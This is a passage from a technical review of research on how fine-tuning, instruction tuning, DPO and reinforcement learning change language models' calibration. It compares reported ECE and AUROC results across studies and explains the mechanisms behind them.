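Ruan and colleagues also tracked the perplexity of reference answers on GPQA (science questions), HumanEval (programming problems) and AlpacaEval (open-ended requests), with a separate LoRA run for each. The AlpacaEval score is the length-corrected share of comparisons in which a judge (here GPT-4o) prefers the model's response to a reference response.

| Epoch | GPQA perplexity | GPQA accuracy | HumanEval perplexity | HumanEval solved | AlpacaEval perplexity | AlpacaEval win rate |
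|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.80 | 5.4% | 1.66 | 37.8% | 4.67 | 0.2% |
| 1 | – | – | – | – | 2.90 | 5.9% |
| 2 | 4.51 | 21.6% | 1.82 | 47.0% | 2.95 | 7.6% |
| 3 | – | – | – | – | 3.23 | 10.3% |
| 4 | 7.47 | 22.3% | 2.13 | 48.2% | – | – |
| 6 | 14.77 | 25.0% | 2.58 | 50.6% | 6.67 | 11.6% |
| 8 | 30.08 | 23.0% | 3.26 | 48.2% | 12.65 | 10.1% |
| 10 | 40.53 | 25.0% | 4.08 | 50.6% | 21.88 | 10.8% |

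Perplexity and task performance diverge most clearly on AlpacaEval, where perplexity was lowest after the first epoch but the win rate nearly doubled between then and epoch 6. On HumanEval, perplexity was lowest before fine-tuning, so choosing a checkpoint by perplexity would have meant keeping the original model, even though it solved 62 problems and the epoch 2 model solved 77.

The accuracy figures for HumanEval and GPQA are imprecise because the test sets are small. From epoch 2 to epoch 10, the gain on HumanEval is six problems out of 164. The gain on GPQA is five questions out of 148, as the other 300 were used for training. A real change of several points could go undetected on either test, so the evidence that accuracy held is weaker than on GSM8K.

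None of these three series includes ECE, so they can't separate overconfidence about wrong answers from a preference for other valid ones.

### What makes the rise come sooner

In Ruan and colleagues' other experiments, which also measured perplexity, the rise came earlier or was steeper with higher learning rates, full fine-tuning and larger models. These results help to explain why one developer sees the effect at epoch 2 and another doesn't see it by epoch 10.

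How much perplexity rises during fine-tuning depends partly on how closely the test questions resemble the training data. Ruan and colleagues tracked perplexity on GSM8K and on unused problems from MetaMathQA. At high learning rates it rose on both, but more steeply on GSM8K, whose solutions differ more from the training solutions. A validation set taken from the training data will therefore tend to understate the problem.

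The other is the size of the dataset. The pattern appeared with 5,000, 30,000 and 100,000 examples, although one might expect a model with more to learn to memorise less of it. Part of the reason is that the number of epochs stayed at ten. With batches of 128, ten epochs take about 390 updates on the smallest set and about 7,800 on the largest, so the model with more data also trained for twenty times as long. The learning rate that gave the best results fell accordingly, from 2×10⁻⁴ on 5,000 examples to 2×10⁻⁵ on 100,000. Adding data while keeping the same learning rate and number of epochs may therefore cause the rise instead of preventing it.

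The 100,000 examples may also be less varied than expected for a set that large, because MetaMathQA derives all its problems from two smaller collections, GSM8K and MATH.

Ruan and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on 10,000 of the maths problems, so it isn't limited to Llama and Qwen. However, the epoch number alone is a poor predictor of when perplexity will start rising.

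### When fine-tuning lowers ECE

The results so far compare an early checkpoint with a late one. Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original can give the opposite answer. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional-Level Uncertainty Quantification for Calibrated Fine-Tuning on LLMs*, developed a calibration method and measured ordinary LoRA as a baseline. These are their figures for Llama 3.1 8B on four multiple-choice tests:

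| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 87.3% | 88.8% | 13.8 points | 6.6 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 74.3% | 78.2% | 11.3 points | 14.1 points |
| OpenBookQA | 72.8% | 88.0% | 11.4 points | 7.3 points |
| ClimateQA | 68.6% | 78.3% | 14.6 points | 13.7 points |

ECE fell on three of the four tests, including ARC-Easy, where it halved. The fall on ClimateQA is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, but the other two are real improvements, so fine-tuning does not always damage calibration.

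Before fine-tuning, the model's ECE on ARC-Easy was 13.8 points and its error rate was 12.7%. Overconfidence alone can't push ECE above the error rate, so the model must have been underconfident on some answers. Fine-tuning raised its confidence, which was a correction for those answers.

On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the likelier cause is that accuracy, which rose by 15 points, caught up with confidence.

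After fine-tuning, ECE was about 60% to 65% of the error rate on all four tests, well below the 90% or more in Xie and colleagues' runs. Training in the two papers may have stopped at different points in the same process. Comparing ECE only before and after fine-tuning can't settle this, because ECE on ARC-Easy could have fallen steadily from 13.8 points to 6.6, or it could have fallen to 3 and then risen to 6.6.

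Niu and colleagues also tested the model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA with questions from other datasets. On ARC-Challenge, its ECE was 14.8 points, 3.5 points higher than before fine-tuning and slightly higher than after training on ARC-Challenge itself. On ARC-Easy, its ECE was 9.6 points, down from 13.8 before fine-tuning. Both changes were in the same direction as when the model trained on those datasets directly. On law questions, which the model answered correctly only 45% of the time, ECE was 29.3 points, but without a figure for the original model, we can't tell how much of that fine-tuning added.

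### Ranking across 216 combinations

*Confident in a Confidence Score* has the broadest collection of results. It tests six models, from the small BART-base to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, on English-to-Afrikaans translation, reading comprehension (SQuAD) and math word problems (GSM8K). With 12 confidence scores, that makes 216 combinations of model, task and score. After fine-tuning, calibration was worse in 112 of them (43 significantly) and better in 104 (47 significantly), so at first sight fine-tuning seems about as likely to improve calibration as to worsen it.

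"Calibration" here means ranking, however. The researchers needed a measure that works when outputs are better or worse instead of right or wrong, as translations are, and chose the prediction-rejection ratio. To compute it, an evaluator discards outputs one at a time, starting with the least confident, and tracks the average quality of those that remain. If the score is informative, the average climbs quickly. The ratio compares the area under that curve with what random and perfect orderings would achieve:

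ratio = (area for the score − area for random order) / (area for perfect order − area for random order)

This formula uses only the order of the scores, so the ratio, like AUROC, can't detect a general rise in confidence. A change in the ratio therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the rise in ECE that Xie and colleagues found.

The nearly even split is also partly an artefact of how the paper treats its 12 scores. Some, such as average token probability, are high when the model is confident. Others, such as average token entropy, are high when it is unsure, and according to an appendix, the paper does not reverse their sign. For BART on SQuAD, the ratio for token probability rose by 0.63 and the ratio for entropy fell by 0.64. Both changes reflect the same improvement, but the tally counts one as better and the other as worse. The two scores moved in opposite directions in all 18 combinations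 of task and model, and pairs like this bring the total closer to an even split regardless of the effect of fine-tuning.

The results are clearer for average token probability alone. It ranked outputs better after fine-tuning than before in 13 of the 18 combinations, and four of the five exceptions were on GSM8K. It also ranked them better at the end of training than after the first epoch in 15 of the 18, although many of these differences were tiny.

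Each run stopped once the validation score had gone two epochs without improving, so few of them can have reached the long plateau where Ruan and colleagues' model spent most of its ten epochs. Up to the stopping point, more training generally didn't harm the ranking. Across all 12 scores, only two of the 110 declines between the first epoch and the last were statistically significant.

The amount of training data had a modest effect. Varying it between 100 and 2,000 examples changed the ratio significantly in 31 of the 216 combinations. Some of these changes occurred because more data also meant more training steps. With the number of steps fixed at 2,500, the ratio changed significantly in 13 combinations.

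A separate analysis in *Confident in a Confidence Score* comes closer to measuring overconfidence in the usual sense. It compares the output for each test question after one epoch with the output at the end of training, to see whether quality and confidence moved in the same direction. With token probability as the score, confidence rose while quality fell more often than the reverse in 13 of the 18 combinations. Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD was the extreme case, with 51% of outputs getting worse while their confidence rose and 12% improving while their confidence fell. For Flan-T5, a small model from Google, the reverse was more common on all three tasks. On translation, 80% of its outputs improved while their confidence fell.

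The upward trend from one epoch to the next was slight. Depending on the task and model, between 51% and 68% of outputs gained confidence in an average epoch, while a large minority lost some. Confidence rose much less uniformly than in the multiple-choice experiments, perhaps because the model can change its whole answer between epochs, and the new answer has its own starting confidence.

For scores based on agreement between samples, the paper reports the opposite tendency, towards underconfidence, in most combinations. This finding is less secure. The score measures how much the wording differs among several samples, and under the formula in the appendix it rises when they disagree. The paper does not mention reversing the sign for this analysis. If the sign was not reversed, a falling score means that the samples agreed more, and the outputs labelled "underconfident" had become both better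 and more confident.

### Why the figures cannot be pooled

These results can't be averaged into a single figure for how much calibration error fine-tuning adds, because even the two most closely matched studies differ. Xie and colleagues and Niu and colleagues both fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on ARC-Challenge. Xie and colleagues' model ended with higher accuracy (81.5% versus 78.2%) but also a higher ECE (17.4 versus 14.1 points).

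The other studies differ in what they count as confidence, in the checkpoint they start from, or in whether they measure the level of confidence at all:

| Source | Model and test | Confidence score | Checkpoints compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Llama3-8B, SciQ | Probability of the option letter | Early and late in one run | ECE from 2.8 to 6.3 points |
| Ruan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Average token probability of a sampled solution | Epochs 3 and 10 | ECE from 14.5 to 20.4 points |
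| Niu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Easy | Predicted probability of the answer | Before and after fine-tuning | ECE from 13.8 to 6.6 points |
| Niu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Challenge | Predicted probability of the answer | Before and after fine-tuning | ECE from 11.3 to 14.1 points |
| *Confident in a Confidence Score* | Six models, three tasks | Average token probability | Before and after fine-tuning | Ranking better in 13 of 18 combinations; ECE not measured |

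## Does it matter whether the model already knew the training answers?

In the experiments in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, models became more overconfident when they trained on answers they already knew than when they trained on the same number of unfamiliar ones. The cause is less clear. However, learning unfamiliar answers can make a model lose facts it used to get right.

### Sorting questions by sampling the model

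The sorting method, SliCK, comes from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024). Before fine-tuning, the researcher asks the model each question using ten prompts, each starting with four randomly chosen worked examples, and records the model's top answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. This gives 170 answers per question. The last column below gives the results for a mid-sized model from Google's PaLM 2 family on EntityQuestions, a set of short factual questions.

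| Category | Answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Top answer right with all ten prompts | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Top answer right with some prompts | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Top answer never right, but at least one random sample is | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers right | 36% |

For its main comparison, *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* counted only HighlyKnown questions as known and only Unknown ones as unknown, leaving out the two categories in between.

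On multiple-choice questions, "unknown" also implies that the model consistently prefers a wrong option. If it were only guessing among four options, it would pick the right one many times in 170 attempts instead of never.

### Six mixes of the same size

The researchers built six training sets from OpenBookQA, a dataset of elementary science questions. The first set contained only questions whose answers the model did not already know, and each later set replaced another fifth of these with known ones, until the sixth contained only known questions. All six sets were the same size, so differences in calibration could not come from the amount of data.

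After fine-tuning, Llama3-8B's ECE rose with the share of known questions in the training set, while its accuracy followed no clear pattern. Even raising the share from zero to one fifth made calibration worse. The trend also held on ARC-Challenge and MathQA, two datasets the model had not trained on.

The Llama3-8B run described at the start, in which accuracy plateaued after about 200 steps (about 400 questions, at two per step), used only questions whose answers the model already knew. When the training questions were all unknown to the model, accuracy and confidence rose together. The model trained on known questions ended with average confidence above 85% on both right and wrong answers. At step 600, its AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the model trained on unknown questions. Average confidence at that step varied by less than 2 points across three random seeds.

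The difference in AUROC suggests that larger logits aren't the whole explanation, since making all the logits larger barely changes how answers rank. But the two models may have got different questions wrong, and some mistakes are easier to flag than others.

The same trend in ECE appeared with Llama2-13B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on OpenBookQA. It also appeared when Llama3-8B trained on MathQA or on MedMCQA, a set of medical questions that the researchers converted from multiple choice to open answers. Full fine-tuning on MathQA and ARC-Challenge gave similar results, so LoRA isn't responsible for the trend.

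Deleting known questions from an ordinary training set doesn't reliably reduce calibration error, even if those questions cause it. Removing 25% of the known data lowered ECE on ARC-Challenge but raised it on OpenBookQA. The researchers suggest that the datasets differ in ways that rule out a universal best ratio. Deletion also makes the training set smaller, which didn't happen in the six mixes. The researchers' remedy, CogCalib, keeps the known questions and restrains the model's confidence on them.

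### Why known answers raise confidence from the first step

*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* offers the intuitive explanation that known questions match what the model learned in pre-training, so confidence overfits quickly, while unknown questions force the model to move its decision boundaries. The gradient from the earlier section on why confidence rises can make part of this explanation precise.

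Suppose training could change only the overall size of the logits, by multiplying them all by a number s. Starting from s = 1, the loss on one question changes at the rate

∂loss/∂s = Σ p_j z_j − z_label

The sum is the average logit, weighted by the model's probabilities. In the silicon example, the logits for A to D were 0.5, 1.0, 0.0 and 2.0, so the weighted average is 1.44. If the label is D, the model's top answer, the derivative is −0.56, so training enlarges the logits and raises confidence. If the label is B, the derivative is +0.44, so training shrinks the logits.

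A known question thus pushes confidence up from the start. An unknown question pushes it down until the model has begun to learn the answer, after which the push reverses. (Real training can also fit an answer in other ways, so this covers only one part of each update.)

### Is it the same mechanism at a faster pace?

This reversal suggests that known data differ only in reaching near-zero loss sooner. Training enlarges the logits once the model gets the training answers right, so this growth would start earlier on known data, and a model trained on unknown data would become just as overconfident if it trained for long enough. Gekhman and colleagues' findings fit this explanation. Their model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and when its validation accuracy peaked, it had fitted most of the known training examples but few of the unknown ones.

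Another possible explanation doesn't depend on pace. A training set of known questions contains only questions the model gets right, so confidence near 100% is accurate for questions of that kind. But the test set also contains questions the model gets wrong, so a model could learn the right confidence for its training population, without memorising anything, and still be overconfident on the test. This would also help explain why deleting known questions gave mixed results, because removing them from a representative sample makes it less representative.

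The OpenBookQA curves can't distinguish between these accounts because they show the models after equal numbers of steps. A better experiment would be to train both models until they fit their training sets equally well, then plot test ECE, AUROC and fitted temperature against training loss. If the two sets of curves coincide, known data only make the model overconfident sooner. If the known-data model is still more overconfident at the same training loss, the choice of questions itself affects overconfidence.

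A further run could make a single pass over a large set of questions whose answers the model already knew, so that no question repeats. Little overconfidence after this run would suggest that memorising repeated questions causes the problem. If the model were instead well calibrated on known questions held out from training but overconfident on an ordinary test set, the selection of questions would be the more likely cause.

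### Training a model on its own answers

In a related experiment, the training answers were already familiar to the model because it had produced them itself. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions, fine-tuned it on those answers for two epochs, and repeated the cycle five times. They measured confidence on 600 multiple-choice questions from a version of MMLU. The original model was already very overconfident, with 96% confidence at 57% accuracy, so they first corrected it with a fitted temperature and applied the same temperature to the later models.

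Over the five rounds, accuracy and AUROC barely changed, but average confidence rose to 4.9 points above accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that overconfidence also grew from round to round under three common self-improvement methods.

Familiar answers don't have to have this effect, though. If the training answers are exact random samples from the model's own distribution, the expected gradient is zero:

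Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

In the silicon example, sampled labels would be D 58% of the time, B 21%, A 13% and C 8%. At those rates, the upward push on D's probability from the D labels exactly cancels the downward push from the other three.

Sumit and colleagues traced the change to two departures from this ideal. The model trained on each answer twice, and the sampling software cut off the least probable tokens. Under this standard procedure, the model's entropy on its own answers fell by 60% over four rounds. Entropy stayed flat when the model trained only once on each answer and the answers were sampled without the cutoff, although this run used only one seed. The model's confidence on the multiple-choice questions still shifted, ending 7.3 points below accuracy, so stable entropy on the training task didn't guarantee stable calibration on another task.

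When the researchers kept only the half of the model's answers that it was most confident in, confidence ended 4.6 points above accuracy, compared with 0.3 points below for a random half. The 4.6-point result comes from one seed. Selecting HighlyKnown questions is an even stricter filter of this kind. When the researchers instead replaced half the model's answers with reference answers, some of which the model would not have given, confidence ended 19 points below accuracy. These results partly support both accounts, since repetition and selection each raised confidence.

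### Updating only when the model does not know the answer

Somers and Kim (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models for Uncertainty Quantification*, tried skipping known answers during training, reasoning that repeated exposure to a fact doesn't make it more correct. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, on MMLU. The control trained normally, while the other updated its weights only when it did not sufficiently "know" an answer.

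Compared with the original model, the control became more overconfident and the conditional model more underconfident. This is to be expected from the derivative above, because skipping every question that the model gets right with enough confidence removes most of the updates that raise confidence and keeps those that lower it. The conditional model's confidence scores were also more evenly spread, which Somers and Kim consider an advantage for later correction. The experiment used only one small model and one dataset, so it suggests, but does not establish, that the direction of miscalibration depends on which examples produce updates.

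Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, found that language models became underconfident after knowledge editing, which changes particular facts in a model without retraining it. Fine-tuning may have a similar effect, but editing changes the weights differently.

### The cost of learning unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues' results give developers a strong reason to be cautious about preferring unknown training data. They fine-tuned PaLM 2 on equally large sets of facts from each category and tested it on other facts. In the table, "early" means the epoch with the best validation accuracy, usually between 5 and 10, and "late" means epoch 50, when the model had fitted all its training examples.

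| Training data | All test facts, early | All test facts, late | HighlyKnown test facts, early | HighlyKnown test facts, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

By epoch 50, the model trained on unknown facts gave false answers to nearly half the questions that the original model had reliably got right. These errors appeared late in training, as the model fitted the unknown examples. Across mixtures of known and unknown data, test accuracy fell roughly linearly as the share of fitted unknown examples grew.

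This is compatible with the calibration results because Gekhman and colleagues counted false answers and did not measure calibration. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time with 95% average confidence, and another is right 70% of the time with 73% average confidence. The second model gives more false answers, but it is overconfident by only 3 percentage points, compared with 15 for the first.

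The length of training matters too. The OpenBookQA comparison stopped at a few hundred steps, while the worst damage to PaLM 2 came after dozens of epochs. If the pace explanation is right, a model trained on unknown answers for that long could end up both less accurate and overconfident.

Training on answers the model didn't know can hurt accuracy even when the questions are multiple-choice. *Learning or Self-aligning?* (2024) took questions that four models could not answer correctly and trained each model either on the right answers or on its own wrong ones. The models trained on their own wrong answers did better on later tests. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, however, accuracy rose as the researchers deleted known questions, so the effect of unknown data on accuracy seems to depend on the dataset.

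### What later work adds

Training on new facts may lower accuracy for reasons other than their novelty. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) first reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The model's accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 points as it learned new ones, but held steady when it trained only on facts it already knew. They then taught the model the countries of up to a million fictional places. Accuracy on real places fell by as much as 39 points when the fictional places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", but by at most 4 points when the names were random codes, although the facts were just as new.

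Kaplan and colleagues conclude that learning new facts interferes with stored facts about similar-looking subjects. This agrees with Ren and Sutherland's formula, in which training on one question affects the model's answer to another more when the model processes the two questions similarly.

Known data can also protect accuracy. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained models on invented biographies and made one type of fact, such as the university a person attended, unknown. A small amount of new data lowered accuracy more when every example of that type was unknown than when some were known. Adding a few known facts near the end of training restored much of the lost accuracy. They measured accuracy and not confidence, so their results don't show whether adding known facts late in training also makes a model more overconfident.

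Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) have looked most closely at confidence while a model learns new facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, they trained small models from scratch on invented biographies. As soon as a model began to learn facts about individual people, it began to make confident wrong predictions about people it had never seen, though it was less confident than it was about people in its training data. Further training on new people quickly damaged what the model had learned about the old ones, while further training on familiar people did not. These results come from initial training, not fine-tuning, but they count against the idea that learning new facts protects a model from overconfidence.

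## Do instruction tuning and reinforcement learning also make models overconfident?

Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning usually make models overconfident too. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, tends to be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, while the assistant built from it tends to be overconfident. Repeated passes over the same examples are one cause, but training that rewards a model for right or popular answers also pushes its probabilities towards 100%, even if no example repeats.

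Post-training usually starts with instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on example requests and responses. Preference training then uses pairs of responses in which a person or another model has picked the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict those choices, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. For maths and other questions whose answers a program can check, developers also use reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

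### Base models and assistants in 2022 and 2023

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic's base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. When the prompt labelled the answer options with letters, the largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities on many tests, including MMLU and a set of questions about common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse, because even the largest model was biased against choosing it.

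In a quick side experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested a model trained with RLHF, and it looked badly miscalibrated. Dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. Because the same temperature worked on all three, RLHF seems mainly to have enlarged the logits. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that changing the temperature could not fix.

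OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) also became less well calibrated during post-training. Its ECE on part of MMLU rose from 0.7 to 7.4 points.

Neither result shows which stage of post-training harms calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) examined the stages separately and found that instruction tuning harmed calibration significantly, but three epochs of RLHF afterwards made it no worse.

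### Six base models and their assistants

In 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six open base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU. They tested each instruction-tuned model twice. One test used the same plain prompt as for the base model, and the other used the chat format, in which a user asks the question and the model replies as the assistant. ECE is in percentage points:

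| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

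On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points and ECE by 13.1 points. The chat format added 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE, so most of the increase in ECE comes from the training rather than the format. "Instruction-tuned" here covers everything the developers did after pre-training, so the comparison can't separate the effects of supervised training from those of reinforcement learning.

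The worst of these assistants are close to the limit where every answer has 100% confidence and ECE equals the error rate. Gemma 3 4B has reached it, with an error rate of 41.9% in chat format, while Llama 3.1 8B is only about halfway there. (The paper describes its ECE as covering all four options of each question. On that definition, a model that was certain of every answer would have an ECE of half its error rate, so these figures probably cover only the chosen answers.)

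Nearly all the accuracy figures in the paper are exact multiples of 1/285, which suggests a test set of 285 questions. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 5 points by chance, so most of the base models may be better calibrated than they look. The increases of 14 to 36 points in Qwen3 4B and the two Gemma models are far too large to be due to chance, but Llama 3.1 70B's 5-point increase could be.

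The pattern is similar for open-ended questions. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Across four datasets and models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but instruction-tuned models were not reliably well calibrated in any answer style. Base models were also no longer well calibrated when they reasoned step by step before answering, so post-training isn't the only thing that can harm calibration.

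Fine-tuning doesn't always make calibration worse. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared models that answer questions about images before and after fine-tuning on several datasets. Calibration improved on more of the datasets than it worsened on.

### The same answer, as the model's own or as the user's

The chat format may matter partly because it shows who gave the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this by presenting the same answer once as the assistant's own earlier reply and once inside the user's message, and asking the model each time how likely the answer was to be right. They did this for all four options of each question, including those the model would never have chosen.

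| Confidence score | Extra confidence in "own" answer (points) | Extra ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 | 9.8 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 17.9 |
| Verbal scale | 26.8 | 26.1 |

These figures are averages over six models, and the size of the effect varied widely. On the verbal scale, Qwen3 30B was 46 points more confident in an answer presented as its own, but Llama 3.1 70B was only 2.5 points more confident. The effect also appeared on school maths problems and open questions, and in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, whose confidence rose by 8 to 22 points depending on the score.

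Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this effect "ownership bias" and suggest that the model treats an answer as well founded when it appears to have given that answer itself. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have produced the opposite result.

The change in confidence is well established, but the improvement in ECE is less impressive than it looks. Only one of the four options is right, so the model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. It added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers were presented as the model's own, and to between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's. With totals that far above 100%, almost anything that lowers confidence will also lower ECE. The change in confidence also did not clearly differ between right and wrong answers. Moving the answer into the user's message therefore makes the model less confident, but not necessarily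 better at spotting mistakes.

### Three training methods on the same data

A direct comparison of training methods requires the same starting model and the same examples for each method. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, made this comparison with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on seven benchmarks. They trained one copy with supervised fine-tuning, one with DPO, and one with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to each question and makes those with above-average reward more probable.

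For the four classification tasks, they took confidence from the probabilities of the possible labels. For maths and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". These are averages over the seven benchmarks:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.2% | 16.3 points | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 3.4 points | 0.879 |
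| GRPO | 80.6% | 13.5 points | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 11.7 points | 0.785 |

Xie, Liu and Yao write in their abstract that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but ECE fell under both, and only DPO lowered AUROC. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy without making the models any less confident. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that more training of this kind didn't fix the overconfidence, but not that such training caused it.

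On CommonsenseQA, the researchers sorted the GRPO model's answers into ten equal groups by confidence. Nine of the ten had an average confidence of 100% after rounding, although their accuracy ranged from 54% to 98%. After supervised fine-tuning, average confidence ranged from 46% in the lowest group to nearly 100% in the highest, and accuracy rose with it.

On trivia questions without reference documents, the GRPO model became too certain both that some answers were wrong and that others were right. Its confidence was close to 0% in the five lowest groups, where up to 44% of the answers were right, and close to 100% in the others. Its average confidence was about 50% and its accuracy was 54%, so it was slightly underconfident overall, but its ECE was still 19.1 points.

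Not all assistants have this problem. Xie, Liu and Yao also tested GLM-4 9B, whose ECE was between 1.6 and 3.7 points on three of the four classification tasks.

### Why rewards sharpen probabilities

Take again the group of two-option questions that a model can't tell apart, where A is right 70% of the time. Suppose the model never sees the same question twice, so it can't memorise any of them. Cross-entropy and a reward for right answers then favour different probabilities:

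| Probability given to A | Average cross-entropy loss | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 99% | 1.39 | 0.70 |

Loss is lowest at 70%, the honest probability. Reward keeps rising all the way to 100%, because a model that wants the most right answers should always choose the likelier option. If p is the probability given to A, the average reward is 0.3 + 0.4p, and its derivative with respect to the gap between the two logits is

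0.4 × p × (1 − p)

This is positive at every probability between 0 and 1, so it always pushes p up, though more weakly as p approaches 100%. Cross-entropy, by contrast, pushes p back down once p passes 70%.

As the earlier section on why confidence rises explained, supervised fine-tuning makes a model overconfident when the model fits a limited sample too closely. Training on new questions would largely prevent this, but it would not help when reinforcement learning rewards right answers, because certainty then earns the most reward across all questions, not just those used in training.

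Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which can stop the growth. If the penalty has weight β, the best log-odds in favour of A in this example are the starting log-odds plus 0.4/β. Xie, Liu and Yao set β to 0.001 for GRPO. That would allow the log-odds to rise by 400, so the penalty would place no practical limit on confidence.

DPO sharpens probabilities by another calculation. Its loss for one pair of responses is

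loss = −ln σ(β × D), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here D is how much training has raised the log-odds of the preferred response over the other, and β is a setting chosen by the developer. Suppose 70% of raters prefer response A to response B. Across many such ratings, the loss is lowest when σ(βD) is 0.7, so D is about 0.85/β. Xie, Liu and Yao used a β of 0.05, which would make D about 17 and multiply the odds of A over B by about 23 million. A model that had learned the raters' preferences exactly would almost never write B, even though 30% of raters preferred it.

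To explain why base models avoid this, Nakkiran and colleagues extend the result of Błasiok and colleagues, described earlier, from classifiers to models that write text. They argue that pre-training should correct any overconfidence that is easy to remove, because doing so lowers the cross-entropy loss. But the model can make this correction only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. It often can for a short answer, but not for one that depends on a long chain of reasoning, which would explain their finding about step-by-step answers.

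Their theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, because the training no longer minimises cross-entropy. It does not predict overconfidence, though. That prediction comes from the reward calculation.

### Preference training and the limits of recalibration

In "preference collapse", a model favours the preferred response even more strongly than human raters do. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option, whether or not it is right. Their results are consistent with this, but they don't separately test whether the tendency carries over.

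They deliberately chose four models that were poorly calibrated after preference training. Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B was fairly well calibrated in their tests, so they used Tulu, a version that other researchers had trained with DPO. The results therefore show how bad calibration can get after preference training, but they can't be used to estimate how bad it usually is.

Their first remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), is ordinary fine-tuning on the letter of the right answer. They used 3,000 multiple-choice questions for five epochs. The second, regularised CFT (RCFT), also trains the model to predict the text of the question, and adds a penalty for miscalibration. In each epoch, the program sorts the training questions by confidence, works out the accuracy in each bin, and pulls the probability of the top option towards that accuracy. These are the ECEs on 2,000 other questions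 from the same datasets, in percentage points:

| Model | After preference training | One fitted temperature | CFT | RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 19.5 | 11.3 | 2.4 | 9.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 15.6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 9.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 9.8 |

CFT also raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points and barely changed how often a judge preferred the models' responses in open-ended conversation. On ARC-Challenge, which was not in the training data, CFT cut ECE from 8.5–13.3 points to 2.3–6.9 points.

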